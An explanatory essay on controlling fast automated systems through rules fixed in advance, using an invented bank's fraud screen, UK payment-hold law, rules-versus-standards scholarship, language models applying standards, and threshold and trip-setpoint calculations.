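# Human control by rules set in advance, for systems too fast to supervise

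## Deciding what to settle in advance

Few systems need every decision fixed beforehand. Even when a machine acts too fast to supervise, people can often still make the final decision on some of what it does. Control in advance, which means configuring a system before it acts instead of approving its decisions one by one, therefore begins with identifying which decisions people can keep. This means looking at each kind of decision separately, even within one system. In a bank's payment software, for example, releasing a small sum to a payee the customer has paid before can be handled quite differently from freezing the customer's account.

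### Four questions

1. Can the decision wait? Compare the time a person needs to notice the case, understand it and change the outcome with the time after which waiting itself does harm.
2. Can someone undo it, at a bearable price and before the consequences spread?
3. Can the designers foresee the cases well enough to write down the right response now?
4. Can people review the cases in the numbers that arise? Multiply cases per day by minutes per case, and compare the result with the minutes the staff have.

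If a decision can wait, and staff can handle the number of such decisions, a person makes it. If it cannot wait but staff can reverse it, the machine makes it, with a check afterwards and a cap on how much may pile up before the check. If a decision can neither wait nor be reversed, the designers have to settle it beforehand with a threshold or a stop condition (an event that makes the system halt or fall back to a safer mode), and they can do that only for cases they can describe. None of these methods works well for urgent, irreversible decisions that the designers did not foresee. For those, the designers must either narrow what the system may do at all or accept a crude safe default.

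It is easy to overestimate what can be undone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, observe that the physical world has no general equivalent to restoring a saved software state. Some software actions are irreversible too, since nobody can recall data once a stranger has read it. Where reversal is possible, someone has to build it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a survey of practice with AI agents, describe a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into chunks that an operator can reverse together. Asking a person after an irreversible step does not help, and Zhu and Cai call it notification rather than control.

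The same survey quotes four triggers for human approval from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. These leave out the number of decisions, which is often the deciding factor.

### A payment screen

An invented bank, which later sections will use again, handles 10 million payments a day. Software scores each one for signs of fraud in a fraction of a second. The bank also employs 200 reviewers, who need three minutes per payment. In an eight-hour day without breaks, they can review 32,000 payments, or 0.32 percent of the total. Software alone decides the other 99.68 percent.

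The four questions sort this bank's decisions roughly as follows (the answers are illustrative).

| Kind of decision | Can it wait? | Can staff undo it? | Can the bank foresee the cases? | Do the numbers fit? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release an ordinary payment | Barely | Rarely, once the payee has moved the money | Mostly | No, almost 10 million a day | Rule fixed in advance |
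| Release a payment that looks suspicious | Yes, for a few days | Rarely | Partly | Yes, if the screen flags few enough | Hold for a reviewer |
| Lock an account that shows signs of a break-in | No | Yes, within hours | Mostly | Yes, afterwards | Act at once, review later |
| Change the screen's own threshold | Yes | For future payments only | No | Yes, a few a month | A person decides |

### Delay, and who pays for it

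Delay is worth considering first because it can let a person make the whole decision. Many systems run at machine speed only because somebody wanted them fast, and adding a pause may reduce the need for a clever threshold.

Britain wrote such a pause into law in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A bank normally has to credit a payment by the end of the next business day. The amendment lets the payer's bank hold it longer if, by that deadline, the bank has established reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The hold may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the payer or others and decide what to do, and it must end by the end of the fourth business day after receipt. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from the payer, unless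 doing so would be unlawful. The announcement of the change, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, describes the extension as 72 hours, but the legal limit is set in business days, so a payment received on a Friday can be held until the following Thursday. The extra time is meant to let banks "break the spell" that a fraudster has cast on a customer, which faster software would not do.

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many payments raise suspicion. The best official figure comes from *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the British government's impact assessments. It puts potential fraud alerts at 0.04 to 0.24 percent of payments, with a Treasury best estimate of 0.12 percent. At the invented bank, the reviewers' 96,000 working minutes would allow 24 minutes per alert at the low end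 (4,000 alerts a day), 8 minutes at the best estimate (12,000) and 4 minutes at the high end (24,000). Each is enough for the three-minute review, but none leaves much time to telephone a frightened customer and talk them out of a transfer, which is the purpose of the hold.

The count is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the same assessment estimated 16 to 27 million alerts, but the Treasury cut the range to 2.7 to 16.4 million after correcting a spreadsheet error. Underestimating the count would do more harm. If the invented bank's screen flagged 0.5 percent of payments, 50,000 cases would arrive each day but staff could review only 32,000, so the queue would grow by 18,000 a day. Even if staff always took the oldest case first, within three working weeks some payments would reach the legal time limit before anyone had opened them, and the software would have decided those cases,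 several days late.

Delays also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Treasury made banks liable for interest and charges that a customer incurs because of a hold, whether or not the payment goes through. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that this should make banks use holds with care. Much of the resistance came from businesses that depend on speed. Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* quotes Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments, who thought the plan well-intentioned but expected consumers to lose out the most. According to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* (2024), the property trade body Propertymark feared that holds would stall house purchases. The consumer group Which? welcomed the power but wanted banks to use it in a targeted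 way. Banks had asked for it because they would have less fraud to reimburse, and payment firms receive £86.3 million of the estimated £87.7 million net benefit. The RPC rated the plan for monitoring the effects weak, so it may be some time before there is evidence on how many honest payments are held.

### Why someone would bind a later choice

It can be better to settle a decision in advance even when it could wait, competent staff could handle the volume, and they would know more by then. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed this for economic policy, with an argument that does not depend on officials being ignorant or short-sighted.

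Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once houses stand, the best remaining choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The government chose the best option open to it at every moment, yet the outcome is worse than under a law that forbade building. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that will invent less.

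A two-period model makes the mechanism exact. Let S be the social objective, π₁ and π₂ the policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ people's decisions. People decide x₁ partly on the policy they expect in period two, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), while x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). An official who chooses π₂ when period two arrives treats x₁ as past and sets

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone who chose π₂ at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

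(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor measures how far people's early decisions shift with the policy they expect, and the bracket measures what that shift is worth. The two choices agree only if one of these is zero, meaning that nobody adjusts to the expected policy or that the adjustment does not matter. In the paper's best-known application, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation exceeds what people expected. A government free to choose each year is tempted to surprise them, people come to expect this, and the country gets more inflation without lower unemployment. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem does not require conflict between groups and arises even in a society of identical households.

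The case for binding rules is strong where other people watch a system and adapt to it. If branch staff may release any held payment when the customer insists, fraudsters will coach their victims to insist.

A second reason to bind decisions in advance applies even when nobody else reacts to the commitment. Suppose a warning sign appears from time to time at a hypothetical plant. Shutting down costs 1 million dollars, while carrying on brings a 2 percent risk of a 100 million dollar loss, an expected cost of 2 million. At these costs, shutting down is right whenever the risk exceeds 1 percent. Over 100 such warnings, always stopping costs 100 million dollars and never stopping costs 200 million on average. But on average 98 of the 100 shutdowns will look needless afterwards. A manager who ignores ten warnings in a row has an 82 percent chance of seeing no accident and can then point to 10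 million dollars saved. The chance of an accident passes 50 percent only at the 35th ignored warning.

A manager who weighed the risks and benefits afresh each time and bore the whole loss would need no rule. But managers predictably lean towards carrying on when superiors judge them by visible results, or when they take their own run of good luck as evidence that carrying on is safe. Owners therefore gain by setting the shutdown rule before the first warning comes.

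### Orders that investors place beforehand

Experiments on investors offer some evidence that binding people to a decision in advance changes their behavior, while good intentions alone do not. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep shares that have lost, which economists call the disposition effect. In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016), 72 participants traded six artificial assets over 30 rounds. One group could only buy and sell by hand. Another could also set price limits at which the computer sold automatically. A third set such limits but received only a message when the price reached one.

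Without limits, participants sold 5.9 percent of the losing holdings they could have sold, compared with 25.2 percent with automatic selling and 5.0 percent with reminders. The share of winners sold was about 14 percent in all three groups. People who were reminded that a holding had reached the selling price they had named mostly did not sell.

The limits were only loosely binding. Participants could change them in every round and buy back an asset at the same price straight after an automatic sale, so the arrangement worked by changing what happened if they did nothing. The evidence is limited because the groups were small, the participants were mostly students playing for about 17 euros, and the reminder group took part in a separate session. Seven of the 22 people compared in the automatic group set no limits at all, yet on average they showed nearly as little of the bias as those who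 set both limits. Fischbacher and colleagues, who published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017, suggest that some of the seven had good self-control to begin with, but it is unclear how much of the effect the automatic sales themselves produced.

An early decision can also carry the bias it was meant to avoid. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, found that investors who were already losing on a share tended to set their selling prices at or above what they had paid, and further above the market price. An investor who places an order after the loss has begun is already reluctant to sell at a loss, which is a reason to set limits before any loss occurs.

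### Later information and escape clauses

The obvious objection to settling a decision in advance is that someone who is free to choose later can do everything a rule would do, and can also use newer information. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a survey of the monetary debate, this apparent advantage of discretion weakened the general case for rules until 1977. Kydland and Prescott's argument from that year answers the objection where people adapt to the choice they expect, but the objection still holds elsewhere.

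A second sensor might become available after the warning and give the all-clear in 60 of the 98 harmless cases. If it never clears a dangerous case, the plant stops 40 times per 100 warnings instead of 100, and the cost falls from 100 million dollars to 40 million. If it wrongly clears one of the two dangerous cases, the cost is 139 million, which is worse than always stopping. The check saves money on average as long as it wrongly clears fewer than about three in ten dangerous cases. Late information is worth using if its error rate is below that threshold, but most managers' hunches have no known error rate.

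Using the sensor does not require discretion either, because the owners can write a rule beforehand that the plant stops unless the second reading is clear. Kydland and Prescott note in one footnote that policies may depend on observable events, and in another that the best policy is partly random in some settings. A bank can do both by fixing a threshold and committing to review a random sample of payments below it, so that fraudsters who work out the threshold still risk being caught.

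When nobody can predict what form relevant information will take, designers add an escape clause, a provision fixed in advance for setting the rule aside. The British payment law requires payments to be credited by the next business day, and its escape clause specifies who may depart from that rule, on what grounds, for what purpose and for how long. Whoever uses the clause must pay. Its trigger, "reasonable grounds", is loose, and how precise such wording should be is a separate question. A price or a time limit matters because a clause with neither restores the discretion that the rule removed.

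The trigger also has to be something that those who would profit from it cannot bring about themselves. If a ban on building in the flood plain lapsed once houses were standing there, builders could end the ban by breaking it. In the payment screen, a customer's assurance that all is well is a poor reason to release a held payment, because a fraudster can arrange it. The result of a call to the payee's bank, or of a check on the age of the receiving account, is much harder to fake.

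## Choosing between precise rules and open standards

A rule states in advance exactly what to do, such as "hold any first payment to a new payee above 5,000 dollars". A standard has to be interpreted in each case, like the requirement that a British bank have "reasonable grounds" before it delays a payment. Designers of systems too fast to supervise used to have to use rules, because only people could apply standards and people were too slow. Language models can now apply a standard to every case, so designers have to choose between the two.

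### How often the decision comes up

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the standard economic treatment, compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because the author has to find the right answers before any case arises. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who must comply, and whoever later judges their conduct, has to work out what the standard requires. That work is repeated with every case, while a rule's author does it once, so the number of cases largely determines which costs less.

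Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 50,000 dollars to write and 0.01 dollars to apply, while a standard costs 500 dollars to write and 20 dollars to apply. After n decisions the totals are 50,000 + 0.01n and 500 + 20n. They are equal at

n = 49,500 / 19.99 ≈ 2,480.

The standard is cheaper below about 2,480 decisions, and the rule is cheaper above that. This assumes that both lead to equally good decisions, which favors the rule. If the rule causes one extra error in every 1,000 decisions, and an error costs 10,000 dollars, errors add an average of 10 dollars to each decision and the rule is cheaper only after about 4,950 decisions. At one extra error in 400, they add 25 dollars, which is more than the 20 dollars it costs to apply the standard, so the rule is never cheaper. The rule can become cheaper only if its rate of extra errors is below a limit just under one in 500.

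| Total cost in dollars (invented figures) | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions | 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no extra errors | 50,010 | 50,100 | 150,000 |
| Rule, 1 extra error in 1,000 | 60,010 | 150,100 | 100,150,000 |
| Rule, 1 extra error in 400 | 75,010 | 300,100 | 250,150,000 |
| Standard, human reviewers | 20,500 | 200,500 | 200,000,500 |

The invented bank, with its 10 million payments a day, would reach 2,480 decisions in about 21 seconds. At that volume, the rule's accuracy matters far more than the cost of writing it. If another million dollars of drafting and testing cut the extra errors from 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,000, the bank would save 15 dollars a payment and recover the money in under ten minutes. The bank could not have people apply the standard to every payment anyway, since its reviewers can handle only 32,000 a day.

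Kaplow's second point is that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than on a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. A customer who knows that the bank holds large first payments can send a house deposit a few days early. A fraudster can use the same knowledge to keep payments below the threshold, so the bank also needs random checks on smaller payments.

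Kaplow also separates when an instruction gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be a single limit or a forty-page table of limits, and a standard can be "act reasonably" or "weigh these twelve factors." By this definition, a machine-learned fraud score with a threshold is a rule, because the bank fixes the score's formula before the payment arrives, even if nobody at the bank can explain it. A bank that finds its rule too crude can therefore add detail before it considers switching to a standard.

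### Where a rule misses its purpose

The extra errors in the table are of two kinds, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A rule makes a generalisation binding. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for instance, stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive. Such a generalisation is over-inclusive where it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't exclude bears.

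The bank's 5,000-dollar rule exists to stop payments that fraudsters have talked customers into making. The rule is over-inclusive because it also covers a house buyer sending 40,000 dollars to her solicitor, and under-inclusive because it misses a fraudster who asks for 4,900 dollars today and another 4,900 tomorrow. The bank can exempt solicitors' accounts and limit the running total, but fraudsters will then look for the next gap, and no drafter foresees every case, a problem lawyers call open texture.

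When a rule handles a case badly, a decision-maker can treat the rule as a rule of thumb and do whatever serves the rule's purpose, which Schauer calls particularism. Rule-based decision-making means following the rule even then. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), people had to file papers "before December 31" and filed on December 31. The Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline, although the drafters had obviously made a mistake.

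Schauer thinks American law mostly sits between the two. Officials follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to, and they look for such a reason only briefly, which he calls a "peek". Ordinary software does not check for such reasons at all. A waiter notices the guide dog, but the payment screen will hold every house deposit over the limit until somebody changes the rule or gives a reviewer the power to release one.

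A reviewer might use that power to release payments that the rule should not have caught, or to hold payments that it should have caught. Schauer observes that narrowing a rule seems a smaller claim to authority than broadening it, but adds that this depends on which mistakes one fears more. The bank has good reason to fear wrong releases more, since it can rarely undo them, so it can safely give reviewers more freedom to hold payments than to release them.

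Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of certainty and predictability as reasons to accept the bad results that rules produce. He puts more weight on how rules allocate power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles an hour decides how fast a car was going, while an officer ordered to "ensure safe driving" also decides what safe driving is. A precise rule leaves that second decision to whoever writes it. The choice therefore depends on how far the author trusts the people who will apply the instruction. Schauer warns against imagining oneself in their place, because the people who actually hold the job may not apply a standard as an ideal judge would.

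### Coding a standard as if it were a rule

Automation can turn a standard into a rule without anyone choosing to. Citron (2008) writes in *Technological Due Process* that software inherently applies rules, because it fixes an outcome in advance for each set of facts. When a public agency automates a standard, the programmers therefore have to invent a rule to stand in for it, although they have neither the authority nor the expertise to make policy, and the public cannot see what they chose.

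Citron concludes that agencies should not automate decisions that call for a standard. Her warning signs include laws under which an official "may" act, vague terms that require weighing conflicting values, and a person's right to raise circumstances that software could not anticipate. She favours automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a bigger risk than automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a computer suggests.

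Her most striking case is Colorado's public benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though staff reviewed and finalised its decisions throughout. One rule applied income and asset limits that no law authorised, which denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer. Correcting that rule took two years.

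The Colorado system is better evidence that rules are hard to code than that standards are, because many of the laws it applied were definite. For example, federal regulations allowed households to count telephone bills as an expense, and the programmers got this wrong. The state had piloted the system for only twenty days. In Kaplow's terms, the agency had put too little work into writing the rules. The system's question to food stamp applicants about whether they were beggars fits Citron's argument better, because someone had to interpret the policy to arrive at it. Citron could not establish whether that person was a programmer or an official.

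She also worries that automation keeps agencies from adopting some policies. A legal services worker she cites said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

Leaving decisions to staff is also risky, because a prejudiced clerk harms the same group repeatedly, while coding errors tend to help some people and hurt others. Citron proposes letting the person decide, but with software that lists the relevant factors and requires written reasons. This would suit the bank's held payments, but it would not help with the millions of payments that no person will ever see.

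### Tailored instructions

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect the choice between rules and standards to disappear. Lawmakers would state a complex goal, and machines would use prediction to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every situation. For example, a driver's dashboard would show a speed limit set for the car, the bend and the weather, replacing both a fixed limit of 55 and a general order to drive safely. The law would keep the flexibility of a standard while giving drivers the clarity of a rule.

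Legal scholars disagree about whether computing pushes the law this way. Pasquale objects in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that code is meant to remove the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language relies on. Pasquale expects most attempts to write legal obligations into software to fail, as earlier attempts to replace all standards with rules did. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* starts from the same advances as Casey and Niblett but makes the opposite forecast. The main drawback of standards is that people cannot be sure how officials will apply them, and better legal search and prediction make standards more attractive by reducing that uncertainty.

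Another problem is that someone still has to state the goal, and a goal such as "stop fraud without burdening honest customers" is itself a standard. Before a machine can turn it into commands, someone must decide how many delayed house deposits are acceptable to prevent one theft. Prediction cannot supply that number, so engineers will choose it if lawmakers do not.

Machine translation of legal texts already produces such hidden choices. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine versions of ten European Union provisions that language models had written in formal logic. A solver searched for cases where the versions gave different answers, and a model then described those cases in words for lawyers to review. The models split into two groups on whether the AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, a point on which legal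 commentators also disagree. An agency that had coded either version would have taken a side without knowing it. Such a comparison helps people write rules for fast systems because it finds the disputed cases while someone with authority can still settle them.

### Letting a model apply the standard

A designer can now leave a standard in plain words, rather than translate it into code, and have a language model apply it to each action. Some makers of AI agents do this with models that review an agent's steps. The bank might write "hold any payment that a careful banker would suspect", and the model would interpret that instruction for each payment before the money moves. This weakens Citron's premise, because nobody has fixed the outcome for a given set of facts beforehand.

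It also removes most of the old cost of standards. If each model call costs 0.02 dollars (again an invented figure), the standard costs 500 + 0.02n, and the rule becomes cheaper only after 4.95 million decisions. An office that makes 1,000 decisions a day would take more than 13 years to make that many. The bank would take half a day, but it should not care much about a cent per payment, because when an error costs 10,000 dollars, one extra error in a million decisions costs just as much.

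The comparison with human reviewers also depends on how many more errors the model makes. The model saves 19.98 dollars a decision, but one extra error in every 500 decisions would cancel that saving. If one payment in 100 is hard to judge, this happens when the model makes an error that reviewers would have avoided on a fifth of the hard payments.

There is some evidence that models can do the task. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports studies suggesting that models apply rules with some grasp of the concepts and do not merely repeat memorised answers. The studies also suggest that machines may now be able to recognise a new feature of a case that matters to people intuitively, which sceptics used to argue they could not do.

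Consistency is a weaker point. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models on retail policies with ambiguous wording, and all four reached the same decision in only 4.2 percent of scenarios. The researchers then ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios with the settings unchanged, and two runs of the same model agreed 44.7 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, at 69.5 percent, while the newer GPT-5 was at 34.2 percent, so newer models are not necessarily more consistent. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, and agreement would be far higher on a bank's ordinary payments, but ambiguous cases are the ones for which a designer would want a standard.

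Models also disagree when they judge finished work against a long written policy. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.42. If each verdict was either "flagged" or "not flagged", two models agreed on about 72 percent of responses, compared with 52 percent expected by chance. According to the paper, most disagreements came from different readings of the principles and few from a model overlooking something. An operator who replaced o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge would have flagged over a third more responses under the same policy.

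Clearer drafting does not fully solve this. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave five separately trained models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, the written principles it uses for its Claude models, and reports that even clearly written rules can lead to divergent judgements. The paper examines a remedy based on courts' conventions for reading statutes, in which the prompt tells the models which method of interpretation to use. A bank using this remedy would recover some control over how the model reads its standard, though the model would also have to interpret the method.

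### Who decides what the standard means

Schauer's point about power applies more strongly to models than to people. When the bank writes a standard for a model, it chooses the words but leaves the model to interpret them in each case. This moves discretion from whoever configured the system to software that another company may have trained and may replace next month. The bank could at least question a human reviewer about a doubtful decision, retrain them, or move them to other work.

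People also apply open standards inconsistently, however. Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that the open standards of the United States Supreme Court often lead to inconsistent and unworkable results, especially in lower courts. Two bank reviewers would also disagree about some payments. The bank can measure how consistent and accurate its reviewers and the model are by giving the same few hundred past cases to several reviewers and several runs of the model, then comparing their decisions with what later proved to be fraud.

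Even if the model matches the reviewers on that test, it differs from them in that a fraudster can usually try again. Suppose the model releases a particular fraudulent payment one time in five, and each attempt is an independent draw. If the fraudster gets the customer to submit it ten times, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The bank can prevent this with an ordinary rule that the first verdict stands for any similar payment until a person has looked at it.

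Repeated runs also show the bank where its wording is unclear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates one reader's uncertainty about a text from disagreement between readers. One reader's uncertainty often comes from missing context, which the bank can supply by showing the model more about the customer. Disagreement between models that are each confident suggests that the bank has yet to decide what its wording means, which more data will not settle.

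The bank could therefore use a cheap rule to release 99 percent of payments, have the model judge the other 100,000 three times each, and send split verdicts to reviewers. The model would cost 6,000 dollars a day. The reviewers could handle at most 32,000 split verdicts a day. At the level of disagreement in *DRIP-R*, there would be at least 55,000, so the arrangement works only if the bank's wording is much clearer than that of those retail policies. When reviewers keep meeting the same dispute, the bank can settle it with a rule, which will soon pay for itself.

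## Calculating a threshold

The method for calculating a threshold depends on what the system measures. Honest payments sometimes look suspicious, so a fraud score is only evidence of fraud, and its threshold has to balance flagging honest payments against missing fraudulent ones. A pressure gauge measures the dangerous quantity itself, so engineers can work backwards from the pressure at which a vessel fails.

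### Balancing two kinds of mistake

The bank's payment screen can stop an honest payment (a false stop) or release a fraudulent one (a miss). Let s be the cost of a false stop, m the cost of a miss and p the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Once the software has some evidence about a payment, let q be the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Stopping it then costs (1 − q)s on average and releasing it costs qm, so stopping is at least as cheap when

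q / (1 − q) ≥ s / m.

The left-hand side is the odds of fraud given the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, it equals the odds before the evidence, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among fraudulent payments than among honest ones. The rule is therefore to stop the payment when

likelihood ratio ≥ (s / m) × (1 − p) / p.

The last factor is the odds against fraud. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a miss costs as much as 200 false stops and that 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. The odds against fraud are 9,999 to 1, and the threshold is 9,999 / 200, or about 50.

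If a new device combined with a day-old payee account appears in 5 percent of frauds and 0.1 percent of honest payments, its likelihood ratio is 50. Among the bank's 10 million daily payments, about 50 frauds and 10,000 honest payments would show this pattern. Stopping them all would cause 200 false stops for each fraud caught, which is the most the bank will accept.

In terms of probability, the same rule is to stop when q is at least s / (s + m), which here is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. The bank should therefore stop some payments that are more than 99 percent likely to be honest. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives the example of a large credit card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

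*Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives the same rule and shows that following it never costs more on average than acting on the base rate alone. The derivation also implies that, if the bank's likelihood ratios are right, evidence that passes a threshold of 50 is at least 50 times rarer among honest payments than among fraudulent ones, so the bank will stop at most 1 honest payment in 50.

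The calculation so far assumes that correct decisions have no cost. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) gives the general form, which replaces the cost of each wrong decision with the difference between that cost and the cost of the right decision. This matters to the bank because stopping a fraudulent payment does not always save the money. If 4 in 10 victims insist on paying even after a reviewer has called them, a correct stop costs 81 units on average, 1 for the hold and 80 for the money lost. It saves only 119 of the 200 units, so the threshold rises from 50 to about 84.

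### When the base rate changes

Fraud can rise quickly, for example when criminals find a weakness in the bank's login page. If 1 payment in 100 becomes fraudulent, the odds against fraud fall to 99 to 1 and the threshold falls to 99 / 200, or about 0.5. Because the threshold is now below 1, the bank should stop a payment when it has no evidence either way, and release it only when the evidence favours honesty by about two to one. If the threshold stayed at 50, the bank would release a payment with a likelihood ratio of 49, which now has a one in three chance of being fraudulent.

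The next table shows the cost of setting the threshold wrongly. It assumes the scores of honest and fraudulent payments follow bell curves of equal width, with the average fraud scoring three standard deviations above the average honest payment. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one false stop.

| Fraud rate | Threshold | Honest payments stopped per day | Frauds missed per day | Daily cost |
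|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 (right) | 25,200 | 422 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 (wrong) | 1,028,000 | 41 | 1,036,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 (wrong) | 25,000 | 42,200 | 8,471,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 (right) | 1,018,000 | 4,100 | 1,847,000 |

Keeping the old threshold during the fraud wave costs more than four times as much as changing it, and keeping the emergency threshold after the wave costs more than nine times as much as changing back.

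The table also shows that the formula does not account for how many payments the bank's reviewers can handle. In normal times the bank stops about 26,000 payments a day, which is within their capacity. During the wave, the calculated threshold stops 1.1 million a day, about 35 times what they can review. The formula uses the same cost for every false stop, but an honest payment would wait far longer at the back of that queue than in a short one. The bank would have to raise the cost it assigns to a false stop and recalculate, or restrict what customers can do until the weakness is fixed.

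A probability score may not reflect a change in the base rate. Suppose a model trained when fraud was 1 in 10,000 gives a payment a 0.3 percent probability of fraud, below the 0.5 percent threshold. If fraud rises to 1 in 100, the same evidence means a probability of about 23 percent. The threshold is still right, because it depends only on the costs, but the score is out of date.

Designers can avoid this by calculating the strength of the evidence separately from the threshold. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) notes that costs and base rates are usually educated guesses, so designers commonly compute the likelihood ratio without them and leave the threshold adjustable. When fraud rises, the bank can then change one number instead of retraining its model. Letting software adjust the threshold automatically raises separate problems.

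The bank should also test the calculated threshold on past cases, because few scores are accurate probabilities. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* compared calculated thresholds with thresholds found from data. When flagging a good edit was counted as more than 30 times as bad as missing vandalism, the calculated thresholds were about 97 percent and up. The threshold found from data was 100 percent, at which the classifier no longer separated vandalism from good edits.

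### Working back from the danger point

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations use safety instrumented systems for protection. Each system has sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with preset limits, and valves or switches that bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers keep it separate from the plant's everyday controls so that one fault cannot disable both. The threshold at which it shuts equipment down is called the trip setpoint.

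Take an invented vessel that fails at 10 bar. In the worst fault that its designers foresee, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second. Shutdown takes 3 seconds, during which the pressure rises by another 0.6 bar, and the sensor may read 0.15 bar too low. So

setpoint ≤ 10 − (0.2 × 3) − 0.15 = 9.25 bar.

If the sensor shows 9.25 bar when the true pressure is 9.4, the pressure peaks at exactly 10, so a prudent designer would set the threshold below 9.25 bar.

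Suppose an operator has to start the shutdown and needs 60 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act. The pressure rises by 12 bar in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at 10 − 12 − 0.6 − 0.15 = −2.75 bar, which is impossible. Even if the vessel started at zero, it would reach 10 bar in 50 seconds, before the operator could act. With an alarm at 8.8 bar, the operator could prevent the failure only if the pressure rose no faster than 0.017 bar a second, a twelfth of the actual rate.

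Nuclear guidance allows people much more than 60 seconds to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises in its guide to reactor instrumentation that new plants should need no operator action during the first 30 minutes of a design basis accident, which is an accident the plant must be designed to withstand. The agency accepts reliance on manual action alone only if the designers can show, among other things, that operators have clear information, written procedures and enough time.

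### Why engineers use several limits

The vessel calculation contains three different numbers, and the IAEA guide gives each its own name.

| Term | What it fixes | Invented vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The boundary within which analysis has shown operation to be safe | 10 bar |
| Analytical limit | The value of the measured quantity at which protection must begin to take effect if the safety limit is to hold | 9.4 bar |
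| Trip setpoint | The reading at which the system acts, allowing for instrument error | 9.25 bar at most |

For simplicity, the vessel example sets the safety limit at the pressure where the vessel fails. A companion IAEA guide to operating limits recommends setting safety limits conservatively enough that exceeding one does not by itself have unacceptable consequences.

Separating the limits is useful because they depend on different evidence. The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit depends on the physics of the accident and the speed of the equipment, while the gap below the analytical limit depends on the instruments. A plant that buys a better sensor has to recalculate only the second gap. Some safety limits apply to quantities that nobody measures directly. In the companion guide's example, the limit is on the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, but the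 system acts on the temperature of the coolant, which the safety analysis links to the cladding temperature.

The same guide places a limit for normal operation below the setpoint and an alarm setting below that limit. The gaps give operators time to correct a slow disturbance before the automatic system shuts the reactor down.

US rules require automatic action to start at a setting, or setpoint, that lets it correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. Early setpoints often failed to meet this requirement. ISA (2000), the instrument engineers' society, described some that were equal to the legal limit, which left no margin for error. Others were so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift, the slow change in its readings, moved them outside the range, and the automatic action could no longer happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first guide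 on the subject in 1975 because of the many reports of drifting setpoints, according to its draft *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (1996).

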